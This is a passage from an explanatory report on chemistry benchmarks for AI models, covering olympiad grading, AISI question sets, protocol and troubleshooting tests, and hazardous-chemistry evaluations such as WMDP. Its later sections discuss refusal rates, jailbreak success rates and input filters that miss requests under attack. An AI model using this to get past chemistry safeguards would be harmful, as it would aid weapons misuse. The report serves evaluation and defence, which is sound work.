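Both AI results are above this threshold, one of them by less than half a point. That margin means little because the threshold and the marks come from different years' exams, and *ChemLabs on ChemO* warns against direct claims of medals for this reason. The normal curve is also a rough fit, since it implies that about one contestant in 28 scored below zero. The olympiad also normally includes a practical exam, which a language model cannot take.

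Marking adds more uncertainty. For *ScienceArena* (2026), former gold medallists graded five model submissions to the 2025 physics and chemistry olympiads. In their chemistry notes, they asked for explicit carbon skeletons, correct stereochemistry and, after a mistake, later structures that followed validly from the wrong one. Two Gemini models also graded the same answers, and their scores for each item differed by an average of 9.3 per cent of the available marks. These differences partly cancel out over a whole exam, unless one grader is consistently more generous. Related models may also share blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that a human examiner would agree with them.

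*Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams* (2025) compared the scores of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with the estimated scores of students on questions with images from the US national olympiad. The leading model was 41.5 points ahead of the students on the 2020 exam and 60.2 points ahead on the 2023 exam. Both comparisons used the same models, so the larger lead on the 2023 exam isn't evidence of AI progress between those years. The students were different, and the questions had come to rely more on images and data. Some other families of models did no better than the students.

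### When the questions or tools change

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has its own organic chemistry test, which it keeps private. It covers tasks such as working out structures from spectra, planning syntheses and predicting reaction products. Anthropic publishes the results in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, as R&D World reports, the best of three models scored 53.9 per cent and the others 48.6 and 31.2. Anthropic then added harder problems that expert chemists had recommended. On this second version, according to Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, the scores were:

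| Model | Organic chemistry, version 2 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.6% |

Because the questions changed, Opus 4.8's lower score does not show that it is worse at organic chemistry than the older model that scored best in the February card. Only the comparison within the second version is sound, and there Opus 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 11 points. Its 2.7-point lead over Mythos 5 is less certain. Anthropic counts 1,260 attempts, but if these include several at each question, the number of different questions is much smaller.

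The tools a model can use affect its score as much as the questions do. Models could run code in both versions of the test, and in the second they could also install software libraries. These tools let a model check a structure, whereas ChemIQ requires it to read structures unaided. The difference between Opus 5's 61.6 per cent and the 57 per cent that the best model scored on ChemIQ therefore does not measure a year's progress. The February runs also excluded extended thinking, a mode in which Claude reasons at length before it answers. Web search further complicates comparisons, because a model may find leaked answers during the test. Anthropic blocks dozens of web addresses to prevent this when its models take Humanity's Last Exam, a very broad test of expert knowledge.

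Anthropic's *Making Claude a chemist* describes another way to guard against leaks. Its test used 20 new compounds from chemistry preprints that appeared after the models' training data ended, five from each of four structural families. One task was to work out a compound's structure from its measured NMR spectra. Anthropic reports that for the more complicated structures, Claude Opus 4.7 was right on most or all attempts when it was also given the structure of the starting material.

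A year earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved only 10 of the 50 drug-like structures in ChemIQ's hardest category. The improvement is probably real, but its size is unclear. The newer test supplied the starting material, which rules out most of the possible answers. ChemIQ did not, though it did supply the molecular formula and several kinds of simulated spectra. Supplying the starting material is realistic, since chemists usually know what they started with. But the newer test covered only 20 compounds, and a developer ran it on its own product.

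### The UK government's Chemistry QA

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023. It has kept its question sets private and tracked scores on them over several years. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released from 2022 to October 2025. The Chemistry QA and Biology QA question sets each contain more than 280 open-ended questions on general knowledge, experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology.

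In its summary, AISI combines biology and chemistry, reporting that models first reached the expert baseline in 2024 and "now exceed it by up to 60%". The detailed results show that the 60 per cent figure is for biology. In 2022, models scored about 23 per cent of the marks in biology, 40 per cent below the expert baseline. They passed the baseline at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best scored 60 per cent above it. AISI says only that chemistry is "quickly catching up".

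AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* has the same mismatch. It states in a heading that models have far surpassed PhD-level expertise in both chemistry and biology, but in the text below it makes that claim only for biology. AISI's wording supports, at most, the conclusion that the best models' lead was smaller in chemistry than in biology.

The 60 per cent is also a relative lead, which is easy to mistake for a difference in points:

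**relative lead = score ÷ expert baseline − 1**

A score 60 per cent above a baseline of 38 per cent is about 61 per cent (38 × 1.6). The same score on the chemistry questions would be a much smaller lead over the baseline there.

| Model's score | Expert baseline | Lead in points | Relative lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 38% (biology) | 23 | 60% |
| 61% | 48% (chemistry) | 13 | 27% |
| 77% | 48% (chemistry) | 29 | 60% |

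A model would need to score about 77 per cent to be 60 per cent ahead of the chemistry experts. Models can reach a larger relative lead where the experts' score is lower, so a perfect model would be 163 per cent ahead in biology but only 108 per cent ahead in chemistry. Relative leads are therefore a poor way to compare progress in the two subjects, and a chart that shows them without the experts' scores can mislead.

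AISI ran each question ten times per model, which reduces the effect of chance on the scores. It plots each model at its original release date, but for some models from before 2025 it tested a later, updated version. If the updates raised scores, the early part of the trend line is too high and the rise looks slower than it was. AISI also says that it may underestimate models' best performance, because it limits their reasoning and does not always build custom tools for them.

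The expert baseline, by contrast, may overstate the models' lead. AISI counts people with four or more years in biosecurity policy among its equivalent professionals. If any of them took the chemistry questions, practising chemists might well score above 48 per cent.

### Saturation and harder tests

A benchmark is saturated when top models score so high that it no longer separates them. ChemPro's two easier tiers have reached that point. Baranwal and Vyas report that OpenAI's o1 scored 97 and 99 per cent on the multiple-choice questions in these tiers, and that a much smaller model that anyone can download scored 97 and 98. The second of these tiers has 335 questions in all, so one point is at most three questions. On the hardest tier, the best models in each size class still scored between 58 and 76 per cent.

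Part of a benchmark can saturate while the rest remains difficult. All three reasoning models scored between 95 and 100 per cent on ChemIQ's questions about how changes to a molecule affect a measured value, even when Runcie and colleagues added noise to the data, but no model scored above 57 per cent overall. Because scores on the saturated questions can no longer show improvement, ChemIQ's overall score will rise more slowly than the models' ability on the remaining tasks. For the same reason, models may still be improving when their scores level off near the maximum on any benchmark.

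Test-makers respond to saturation by writing harder questions, and scores fall. On ChemInsight, even Gemini 3 Pro earned little more than a quarter of the points, although other AI systems had already reached roughly gold-medal marks on the chemistry olympiad. Hu and colleagues had set out to write hard questions, and a low score on a new test partly reflects success in doing so. It therefore reveals little about the speed of progress until later models take the same test.

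The ChemInsight result is also dated, because Hu and colleagues tested no model released after December 2025, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They tested GPT-5, two Gemini models, four models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen3 and two models from Ant Group, but no Claude model from Anthropic and no Grok model from xAI. A newer model may already have passed the experts, whose scope score of 36.3 per cent was less than nine points above Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini 3 Pro had scored nearly seven points higher than its predecessor.

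For models of late 2026, the closest evidence comes from a neighbouring field. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in materials science from October 2026, reports the following scores for general-purpose models:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 47.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.3% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 45.0% |

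GPT-6 Astra's interval runs from about 49 to 58 per cent. Its lead over the two open-weight models is statistically significant, but Claude Opus 5.5 does not differ significantly from either of them. AISI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed models by four to eight months on general tests in 2025. These results are consistent with a short lag in materials science too. A short lag matters for misuse because open-weight models have weaker safeguards.

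Some new tests cover chemistry that older ones left out. *SupraBench* (2026) says that leading models can rival or exceed chemists on ChemBench's textbook-style questions, but that existing benchmarks for language models mostly test one molecule or system at a time. Its questions are about how a larger molecule holds a smaller one, which matters for drug delivery and chemical sensors.

*onepot-Bench 0* (2026) tests skills closer to laboratory work. In August 2026, leading models did reasonably well on its basic questions about small molecules, but even the strongest were only modestly better than chance at predicting the outcome of reactions. They had particular trouble with metal-catalysed reactions. More than a year earlier, o3-mini had correctly predicted the products of up to 56 per cent of reactions on ChemIQ, but those questions used nine standard reaction types with one clear product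 each. That is much easier than predicting how a particular reaction will turn out under particular conditions. The models tested on *onepot-Bench 0* could not run experiments, so the results do not show how well a model would do if it could learn from them.

### Why the scores rose

The best evidence on why scores have risen concerns how much a model reasons when answering. Runcie and colleagues ran o3-mini on the same questions at three levels of reasoning. Nothing else about the model changed, so the differences in score come from the amount of reasoning.

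| Task | GPT-4o | o3-mini, low | o3-mini, medium | o3-mini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a drug-like molecule | 0% | 10% | 18% | 29% |
| Predicting a reaction's product | 18% | 36% | 51% | 56% |

Longer reasoning nearly tripled the score for naming molecules. It lets a model divide a structure into parts, try an answer and check it. In one reaction problem, o3-mini wrote a wrong name for a molecule, then corrected it. OpenAI releases only a summary of this reasoning, which may not match how the model reached its answer, but the scores do not depend on the summary.

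Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped improving at its three highest reasoning settings. Runcie and colleagues noticed that it had also stopped using the additional reasoning allowance, so they could not tell whether longer reasoning would have helped. Even at its lowest setting, o3-mini predicted twice as many products as GPT-4o, which suggests that differences in training also explain some of the gap between the two models.

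A large part of that training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and the training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Chemistry has many suitable problems because software can quickly check a formula, name or structure. An early example was ether0, a model that the research organisation FutureHouse trained on such problems in 2025.

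Developers of the largest models seldom disclose how much chemistry their training includes. Some of the gains probably come from training in mathematics and programming. For instance, ChemIQ's nearly saturated category mostly requires solving simultaneous equations.

If training on checkable answers drove the gains, scores should have risen most where software can check the answers. The ChemInsight results broadly fit this. Hu and colleagues break the points down by the ability each question tests, and many questions count towards more than one ability.

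| Ability | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the type of reaction | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| Writing structures in context | 10.6% | 20.2% |
| Calculation and counting | 37.1% | 54.8% |
| Relating structure to properties | 42.1% | 39.6% |
| Predicting which product will dominate | 30.4% | 29.1% |
| Thinking in three dimensions | 18.1% | 19.1% |

Scores for the first two abilities doubled, and calculation improved by nearly 18 points. The other three barely changed. In the question bundles that Hu and colleagues print, the reaction and structure questions require an exact structure as the answer, while the question on properties and selectivity asks for a written explanation. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from two models and calculation accounts for just 17 points of the test. Better handling of SMILES, whatever its cause, would also produce much the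 same pattern.

Anthropic offers a similar explanation for the uneven pace across the sciences. It thinks AI has advanced fastest in fields such as mathematics, where answers are quick to check, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* adds that models are now starting to speed up experimental work too, where checking is more complex and expensive. The weak predictions of reaction outcomes in *onepot-Bench 0* fit this explanation, since often only an experiment can show how a reaction will go. The paper concludes that further progress will need private experimental data and feedback from a working laboratory.

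Larger models do not always score higher on chemistry benchmarks. AISI attributes AI progress in general to better algorithms, more and better data, and more computing power, and more computing power often means a larger model. On ChemPro's hardest tier, the best open model with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 58 per cent. The best with 14 billion scored 74 per cent, and the best with about 70 billion scored 71 per cent.

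Specialist training can raise scores sharply, but it does not always work. In *MolecularIQ* (2026), eight small chemistry models had to write molecules that met set conditions, and most of their scores were below 3 per cent. A reasoning model had the highest score, 16.7 per cent in one category, but two other reasoning models scored close to zero.

OpenAI had more success starting from a larger model. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* describes a version of GPT-5.5 trained further for the life sciences and tested on medicinal chemistry, among other subjects. This version outperformed the ordinary GPT-5.5 on beneficial biological tasks, often using less text to reach an answer. OpenAI limits access to approved organisations.

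A developer cannot prevent others from training a model further once it has released the model's files. In *FrontierMat*, training on materials science raised the score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, from 36.7 to 55.4 per cent, which is within the margin of error of GPT-6 Astra's score. The adapted model and the benchmark come from the same project, so the training material may resemble the test questions more closely than an outsider's would. Even if the true gain is smaller, an open-weight model's score at release can understate what it will be able to do after someone has trained it for a particular field.

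## Tests of practical laboratory help

Answering chemistry questions is only part of helping someone in a laboratory. AISI considers knowledge alone far from enough for a model to match the support that PhD researchers give. Evaluators therefore also ask models to write protocols (step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure), diagnose failed experiments, and interpret photographs and instrument output. AISI has published some of the most prominent results from such tests, but most of the results it assigns to a single field are about biology.

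### Writing a protocol

Two chemists may purify the same compound with different solvents and both succeed, so an evaluator can't mark a protocol against a single correct answer. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, December 2024) explains AISI's solution. Each task gives the model a broad goal and asks for detailed instructions that a human expert would need several hours to write. Specialists write a rubric, or list of marking criteria, and a language model judges the response against it.

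The rubric runs from 0 to 10, and each level adds requirements to those of the level below. The judge works upwards and stops at the first level that the plan fails. A plan counts as feasible if it scores at least 5, and a higher score should mean a better chance of success. Any plan below that threshold lacks something essential and would not work as written. The judge grades each plan ten times, and AISI reports the median.

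Because the judge stops early, a plan that misses one requirement at level 3 scores 2, even if it meets every other requirement. Pencharz and colleagues therefore also award partial credit, with one to four points for each requirement the plan meets anywhere in the rubric. The main score is more relevant to a novice who follows the plan exactly, and partial credit to a trained person who could spot and fill the gap.

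In the published example, which is harmless, the model has to explain how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread through pollen. The judge rated 86 per cent of the plans from OpenAI's o1-preview as feasible, and 61 per cent of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came second. Human experts then regraded a small sample of the plans that the judge had passed, and lowered the scores of more than 70 per cent of them. Many of these plans used a generic carrier for the new gene, while the rubric required a named one.

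Pencharz and colleagues don't say how many of the downgraded plans fell below 5. If all of them did, and o1-preview's plans were downgraded at the same rate as the rest of the sample, its share of feasible plans would drop from 86 to about 26 per cent. If a competent technician could easily choose the carrier, the judge's figure may be closer to the truth. The rubric can also score valid methods too low if its writers did not think of them, as ChemInsight's marking rules can.

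A year later, AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models had first written feasible protocols in late 2024 and could now do so consistently. It also checked selected protocols in a real laboratory and found them feasible. This is much better evidence than a judge's score, but AISI does not say how many protocols it tried, how it chose them or whether any failed. The check therefore shows that some highly rated plans work, but not what share of them do. The review *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) recommends that researchers report failed procedures and human interventions along with successes.

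These protocol results are about biology. The overview in AISI's report labels them as chemistry and biology, but the caption to the detailed results describes three tasks on dual-use biology procedures. AISI says this kind of test can cover chemistry protocols, but it gives no scores for them. A model that can plan the genetic modification of a plant may also be good at planning a chemical purification, but these tasks didn't test that.

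### How far to trust the marking

*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), also a biology benchmark, uses a different method of marking. In each of its 149 tasks, a scientist asks for a change to a published protocol. The judge assesses one criterion at a time, so an answer can still earn credit for good work after an early mistake.

For *LabCompiler* (2026), which tests tasks such as repairing faulty protocols, two experts independently regraded a 30 per cent sample of answers without seeing the judge's scores. On each task, the experts' overall score was within two percentage points of the judge's. This result can't be compared directly with AISI's petunia result, which looks far worse. *LabCompiler* compared overall scores, in which generous and harsh mistakes can cancel out, whereas AISI's experts regraded only plans that the judge had passed, so they were bound to find mostly generous mistakes.

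*Crucible* (2026), a set of 1,078 chemistry tasks, uses fixed checks instead of a model judge. This makes the marking consistent, but when a model plans how to make a molecule, a valid route loses marks if it differs from the reference route, which comes from a patent. Two DeepSeek models lost more marks this way than by proposing unusable routes, so their scores probably understate how often they gave a workable answer.

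### Diagnosing a failed experiment

AISI's troubleshooting questions are a subset of its Chemistry QA and Biology QA sets. They describe common experimental problems and ask for advice, and a group of AI models marks the answers. Human experts scored 44 per cent in biology and 38 per cent in chemistry. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model AISI tested could do so.

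AISI says the best systems now score almost 90 per cent higher than the experts. It gives this figure alongside the experts' biology score of 44 per cent, so the best systems scored a little under 84 per cent in biology. An equal relative lead in chemistry would mean a score of about 72 per cent, but AISI's text gives no separate figure for chemistry. The experts may have scored low because some sensible advice was marked wrong or because, as with ChemBench, many questions were outside their specialties.

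The chemistry results in *onepot-Bench 0* are much less impressive. The company behind it, which has an automated laboratory, gave language models the ingredients, intended product and conditions of 640 reactions, half of which had failed, and asked whether each had worked. A simple statistical model that the company trained on its own data beat the best language model in seven of the eight classes of reaction. The statistical model had the advantage of having learned from the same laboratory's experiments, but its success shows that the outcomes followed patterns that the language models had not learned.

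More reasoning did not significantly improve the language models' predictions, although it greatly improved their scores on ChemIQ's structure problems. Most models outside the Claude family also overestimated the chance that reactions would work. A model with that bias might recommend that a chemist repeat a step more carefully when the plan was at fault.

In a separate test, the models compared 95 pairs of reactions that differed only in the catalyst, the substance that speeds up the reaction, and had to pick the catalyst that worked. None did significantly better than chance. But with so few pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so the test could easily miss a modest ability.

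The two sets of results are compatible. AISI's questions are about common problems, many of which are discussed in manuals and online forums, but the outcome of a particular reaction under particular conditions may never have been published. So models are likely to be more useful to someone who has made a common mistake than to someone whose reaction is failing for an unknown reason.

Real troubleshooting also takes several steps, as a chemist tries something, looks at the result and decides what to do next. *ChemDeduce* (2026) imitates this by having a model identify an unknown chemical through simulated experiments. It scores the final answer and also whether the model followed laboratory rules, chose informative tests and gathered enough evidence before deciding. Because the experiments are simulated, the model never has to handle a real sample.

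### Spotting hazards

Good laboratory advice must also keep the user safe. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on safety in chemistry, biology and physics laboratories. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios, each with several open-ended questions.

| Task | Questions | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, text only | 632 | GPT-4o | 86.6% |
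| Multiple choice with an image | 133 | GPT-4o | 85.0% |
| Finding the hazards in a scenario | 1,616 | GPT-4o mini | 67.9% |
| Predicting what an unsafe action would cause | 1,512 | DeepSeek R1 | 85.9% |

Models did worst when they had to find the hazards themselves. On average, they identified 70 per cent of the most common hazards but only 53 per cent of the problems that could arise from using equipment or materials improperly. In a scenario where students heat flammable solvents in open containers, GPT-4o warned repeatedly about fire but left out burns from hot containers and the health effects of breathing the vapour. On both kinds of scenario question, models did better in biology and physics than in chemistry.

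GPT-4o mini came first partly because the hazard test gives credit for each expected hazard a model mentions, so a longer list has a better chance of earning marks. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list exactly three, five or ten hazards, the larger GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini. A fixed length is also closer to what a user needs, since a long list can obscure the most important warning.

GPT-4o may have led on the text-only questions partly because it wrote the first drafts, which experts then corrected. Zhou and colleagues compared their own questions with ones from university safety courses and found no consistent difference in scores. However, all the university questions were image questions, so the comparison can't rule out an advantage for GPT-4o on the text-only ones.

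These models all date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. Advice that overlooks a hazard endangers an honest student, but it could also hinder misuse, because an attacker who followed it would be more likely to injure himself before he could harm anyone else.

### Reading photographs and instrument output

AISI's image tasks cover problems a novice would face when following a protocol, such as contamination or a confusing instrument reading. Each question combines an image with the kind of message a novice might write. Beginners may not know how to describe what has gone wrong, but they can usually photograph it. Experts scored 42, 48 and 64 per cent on the three sets of tasks. AISI says that models' answers were far worse than a PhD student's advice until mid-2025, when models first outperformed the experts.

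It isn't clear how much of this result applies to chemistry, because AISI does not name the tasks or assign them to a field. It says that models can now analyse images of glassware and bacterial colonies. But it also says that the image tasks build on its protocol tasks, whose published examples are biological.

For chemistry alone, MaCBench provides an older comparison. Alampara and colleagues found that four models from 2024 recognised laboratory equipment 77 per cent of the time on average. They scored only 46 per cent on questions about laboratory safety, such as which of two similar set-ups was more dangerous, and 35 per cent on reading mass spectra and NMR spectra. The last figure is especially uncertain because it is based on about 20 questions, or 1.7 per cent of the benchmark. For a single model with that score, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 14 to 56 per cent.

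Models have probably improved a good deal since then, judging by Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7 on NMR data. But chemists usually identify an unknown compound by combining several kinds of measurement, each of which reveals something different about its structure. *SpecX* (2026) is a large benchmark for this task, with NMR, infrared, mass and other spectra of the same compounds.

Guo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *ChemArgus*, separate misread images from poor chemistry by pairing every image with a written description of what a competent reader would see in it. They also use three ways of asking to find out where a long solution goes wrong. Their problems are at the level of chemistry competitions, so they are a test of reasoning more than of laboratory help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored:

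- 23.2 per cent when it had to solve the whole problem at once;
- 28.8 per cent when it answered one part at a time, using its own earlier answers;
- 30.4 per cent when it received the correct answer to the previous part.

Replacing the model's earlier answers with correct ones raised its score by only 1.6 points. Most of the lost marks therefore came from mistakes on individual steps rather than earlier mistakes carried forward. If the same is true of laboratory problems, a user who corrected the model after each step would still get wrong answers to most of the following steps.

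### What a written answer can stand in for

A simple school experiment shows what these tests leave out. A student uses thin-layer chromatography to separate the pigments in spinach. She puts a spot of extract near the bottom of a coated plate and stands the plate in a little solvent, which creeps upwards and carries the pigments with it. Each pigment travels a characteristic fraction of the solvent's distance:

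**retention factor = distance moved by the pigment ÷ distance moved by the solvent**

Suppose she expects a value of 0.40 for one pigment. She measures 3.0 centimetres for the pigment and 5.0 for the solvent, which gives 0.60, and asks a model what went wrong. A good answer would suggest that the solvent mixture was different, that the spot is another pigment or that she measured badly. It would also suggest running a known sample next to hers on a new plate. A written test can assess this advice quite well because the advice is text.

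But suppose the solvent had really climbed 7.5 centimetres, and she had guessed the distance because the plate dried before she marked it. The correct value is 3.0 ÷ 7.5 = 0.40, and nothing is wrong with the pigment. She doesn't mention the guess because she doesn't know that it matters, and a photograph of the dry plate might not reveal it. An experienced teacher standing beside her would have seen the mistake happen.

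The person who writes a test question has usually already noticed the relevant details and included them. A model's score then measures how well it reasons from a good description, which a novice may be unable to give. Experienced chemists give better descriptions and can tell which suggestions are worth trying, so the scores may better predict how much a model would help them. People disagree about how much of this practical skill, if any, a model can pass on.

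Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge much of this problem. Their tasks involve no trial and error, and they expect the ability to rescue a failed experiment to be a major bottleneck in real laboratories, so they consider it unclear whether a high score on a written protocol predicts success at the bench. They propose, among other improvements, taking questions from real conversations between models and people doing experiments, including unhelpful ones where a user sends a picture of a dish and asks whether it looks right.

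## Tests of hazardous and dual-use chemistry

Most tests of laboratory help use harmless procedures, which give a model no reason to refuse. When the questions concern poisons or chemical weapons, a model may be able to answer but refuse to. A result from such a test can reflect the model's knowledge, how often it refuses, or how well its safeguards resist attempts to defeat them. One of these can rise while another falls, so a single score on dangerous chemistry is easy to misread.

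### How refusals distort a score

Most benchmarks give no marks for a refusal. If a model refuses easy and hard questions at the same rate:

**score = share of questions answered × accuracy on the questions answered**

If refusals are marked wrong, a model that refuses 30 per cent of the questions and answers 80 per cent of the rest correctly scores 0.70 × 0.80, or 56 per cent. A model that answers every question and gets 56 per cent right earns the same score, so readers cannot infer a model's true accuracy from its score alone. Even if they know the first model's refusal rate, they can tell only that its true accuracy is between 56 per cent (if it would have got every refused question wrong) and 86 per cent (if it would have got them all right).

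Refusals can also hide a trend, as in this example with invented numbers:

| Model | Accuracy when it answers | Share refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 70% | 5% | 66.5% |
| Newer | 85% | 25% | 63.8% |

The newer model scores lower although it knows more chemistry, and anyone who overcame its refusals would have the better adviser.

Developers usually measure capability with the safeguards off, so that refusals don't lower the score. They can disconnect a filter because it is a separate program, but trained refusal is part of the model itself, so they have to prepare a different version without it. An outside tester who has only the public version can at least report the refusal rate next to the score.

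### WMDP-Chemistry

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a widely used test of hazardous knowledge. It contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop (Li, Pan and colleagues, *The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). Academics and technical consultants worked out how a model might help an attacker, then wrote questions about the knowledge involved. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

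Publishing a test of weapons knowledge risks revealing that knowledge. Li and colleagues therefore left out the most sensitive details and anything covered by US export controls. They also left out general science, which they want models to keep. Their questions fall between these extremes and cover prerequisites for the dangerous material, individual components of it, or closely related subjects. For chemistry topics where possible questions range from harmless to very sensitive, they wrote questions near the boundary between the two.

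According to Li and colleagues, a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps. Similarly, someone who fails a test about instruments and weather almost certainly can't fly an airliner, but someone who passes may not be able to either. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) also cautions that a high score indicates greater capability but not necessarily greater risk.

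xAI has published chemistry scores for a series of its Grok models, all with the safeguards off.

| Model | Published | WMDP-Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, for businesses | August 2025 | 83% |
| Grok 4, on the web | August 2025 | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 84% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 90% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 87.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 85.3% |

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports a score of 87.3 per cent on WMDP-Chemistry. This is lower than the score three months earlier in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), and the score in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is lower still. The decline probably doesn't mean that Grok's knowledge of chemistry got worse. Two versions of Grok 4 differed by two points, and on a test of 400 questions the gap between Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6 would come to only 19 questions. Remaining refusals could also explain some of the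 decline, since xAI gives no refusal rate for this test. Scores are already so high that WMDP-Chemistry can show little further progress.

### A weak baseline and a public test

The human baseline for the chemistry questions is 43 per cent, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). Grok 4.5 scored about twice that. But each question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25 per cent, and the people behind the baseline were only 18 points above it. The correction for guessing makes the difference plainer:

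**people: (0.43 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.24**

**Grok 4.5: (0.873 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.83**

After correcting for guessing, on the assumption that all guesses were blind, the people scored about 24 per cent and the model about 83 per cent. The model's lead is real, but most of the material was evidently unfamiliar to the people. Few chemists work with chemical weapons, even in defence. xAI acknowledges that baselines like this one probably understate how well people with experience in a question's particular field would do. The weakness of the comparison matters in practice because xAI uses WMDP to check models against its safety thresholds.

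WMDP is also public, which makes contamination likely. The main training data for Grok 4.5 runs to January 2026, nearly two years after the questions appeared.

These weaknesses matter more because WMDP is the only chemistry benchmark in the Grok 4.20 card. Five benchmarks in the card cover biology, including laboratory troubleshooting and the reading of scientific figures. Like many evaluators, xAI puts biological weapons first, so its only published measurement of hazardous chemistry capability is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

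Li and colleagues also designed WMDP to study unlearning, which is extra training that removes particular knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. Their method lowered WMDP scores and mostly preserved general ability. An unlearned model has an advantage over one that merely refuses, because it has no dangerous knowledge to reveal if its safeguards fail. Legitimate users lose the knowledge as well, so Li and colleagues suggest giving approved researchers a version that still has it.

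Unlearning can make WMDP scores a less reliable proxy for sensitive knowledge. The scores are informative because a model that knows the tested facts probably also knows related, more sensitive ones. If a developer removed only the tested facts, the score would fall, but the sensitive knowledge might remain.

### Three results for one model

The Grok 4.5 card reports knowledge, refusal and resistance to attack separately:

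| What xAI measured | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on WMDP-Chemistry | Off | 87.3% |
| Dangerous chemistry questions refused | On | 96.7% |
| Harmful requests answered under attack, all subjects | On | 0.73% |

All three can be true at once, but a reader might think Grok 4.5 very dangerous from the top figure alone or very safe from the bottom one alone.

The figures also come from different questions. Grok 4.5 failed to refuse 3.3 per cent of the dangerous chemistry questions, but answered only 0.73 per cent of requests when testers were trying to get past its safeguards. Attacks would normally raise the rate if the requests were the same, but the attack test covers every kind of forbidden content, so it can't show how well the chemistry safeguards work.

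The Grok 4.1 model card reports separate chemistry results for the filter that screens incoming requests. In xAI's tests, the filter missed almost none of the direct questions about restricted chemistry but missed 12 per cent under attack, so a test with only direct questions would have overstated its reliability. The share of harmful answers would be lower than 12 per cent, because a request that passes the filter still reaches a model trained to refuse.

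Results also depend on which attacks the testers choose. On xAI's standard set, the share of harmful requests answered fell from 0.73 per cent for Grok 4.5 to 0.04 per cent for Grok 4.6. On another set, StrongREJECT, the share rose from 1.5 to 3.9 per cent. To its credit, xAI published both results rather than only the one that showed improvement.

Grok 4.6 also refused every dangerous chemistry question in xAI's own test. A model that refused all chemistry questions would do just as well, so this refusal rate means little without the rate for harmless questions. xAI includes harmless questions in its chemistry set but doesn't report a separate result for them in its cards.

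FORTRESS, a benchmark from Scale AI's research arm, Scale Labs, covers chemical and other weapons, political violence and crime. It gives each model one score for harmful answers and another for refusals of harmless requests, and a model can do badly on both.

### When the wrong answer is the danger

ChemSafetyBench, a chemistry benchmark from 2024, uses the word "unsafe" for two different failures. Some questions ask about the hazards of a substance or whether a particular use is permissible, and the danger is a false answer, such as an assurance that a poisonous pesticide is harmless. Other questions ask for help making controlled substances, where an accurate answer is dangerous. As a model learns more chemistry, it should make fewer mistakes on the first kind of question, but it can also give more accurate help on the second. A combined safety score could therefore stay the same while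 both risks changed.

The benchmark has more than 30,000 samples. The review *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* treats the benchmark's findings as provisional because they have not been peer-reviewed. SOSBench, another test of unsafe answers, covers chemistry and five other high-risk scientific fields.

*The Dual-use Dilemma in LLMs* (2025) focuses on whether a model can tell legitimate chemistry requests from illegitimate ones. Its data include lists of controlled substances, which make it easy to produce many clearly labeled questions. But a model could do well just by learning which names to avoid, and such lists leave out many dangerous chemicals.

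Few of these tests give a model credit for helping defenders. In the newsletter article *Mind the Chemical Gap*, osint4cbrne accepts that tests of recall catch a real risk but proposes adding tests of detection. A model would receive fragments of public information, such as an oddity in customs records, and have to pick out the ones that deserve attention. The questions would come from publicly known cases, mixed with innocent ones that look similar.

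### DualChem's ambiguous questions

Real users seldom say that they want to hurt someone. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). The questions cover molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation and information management.

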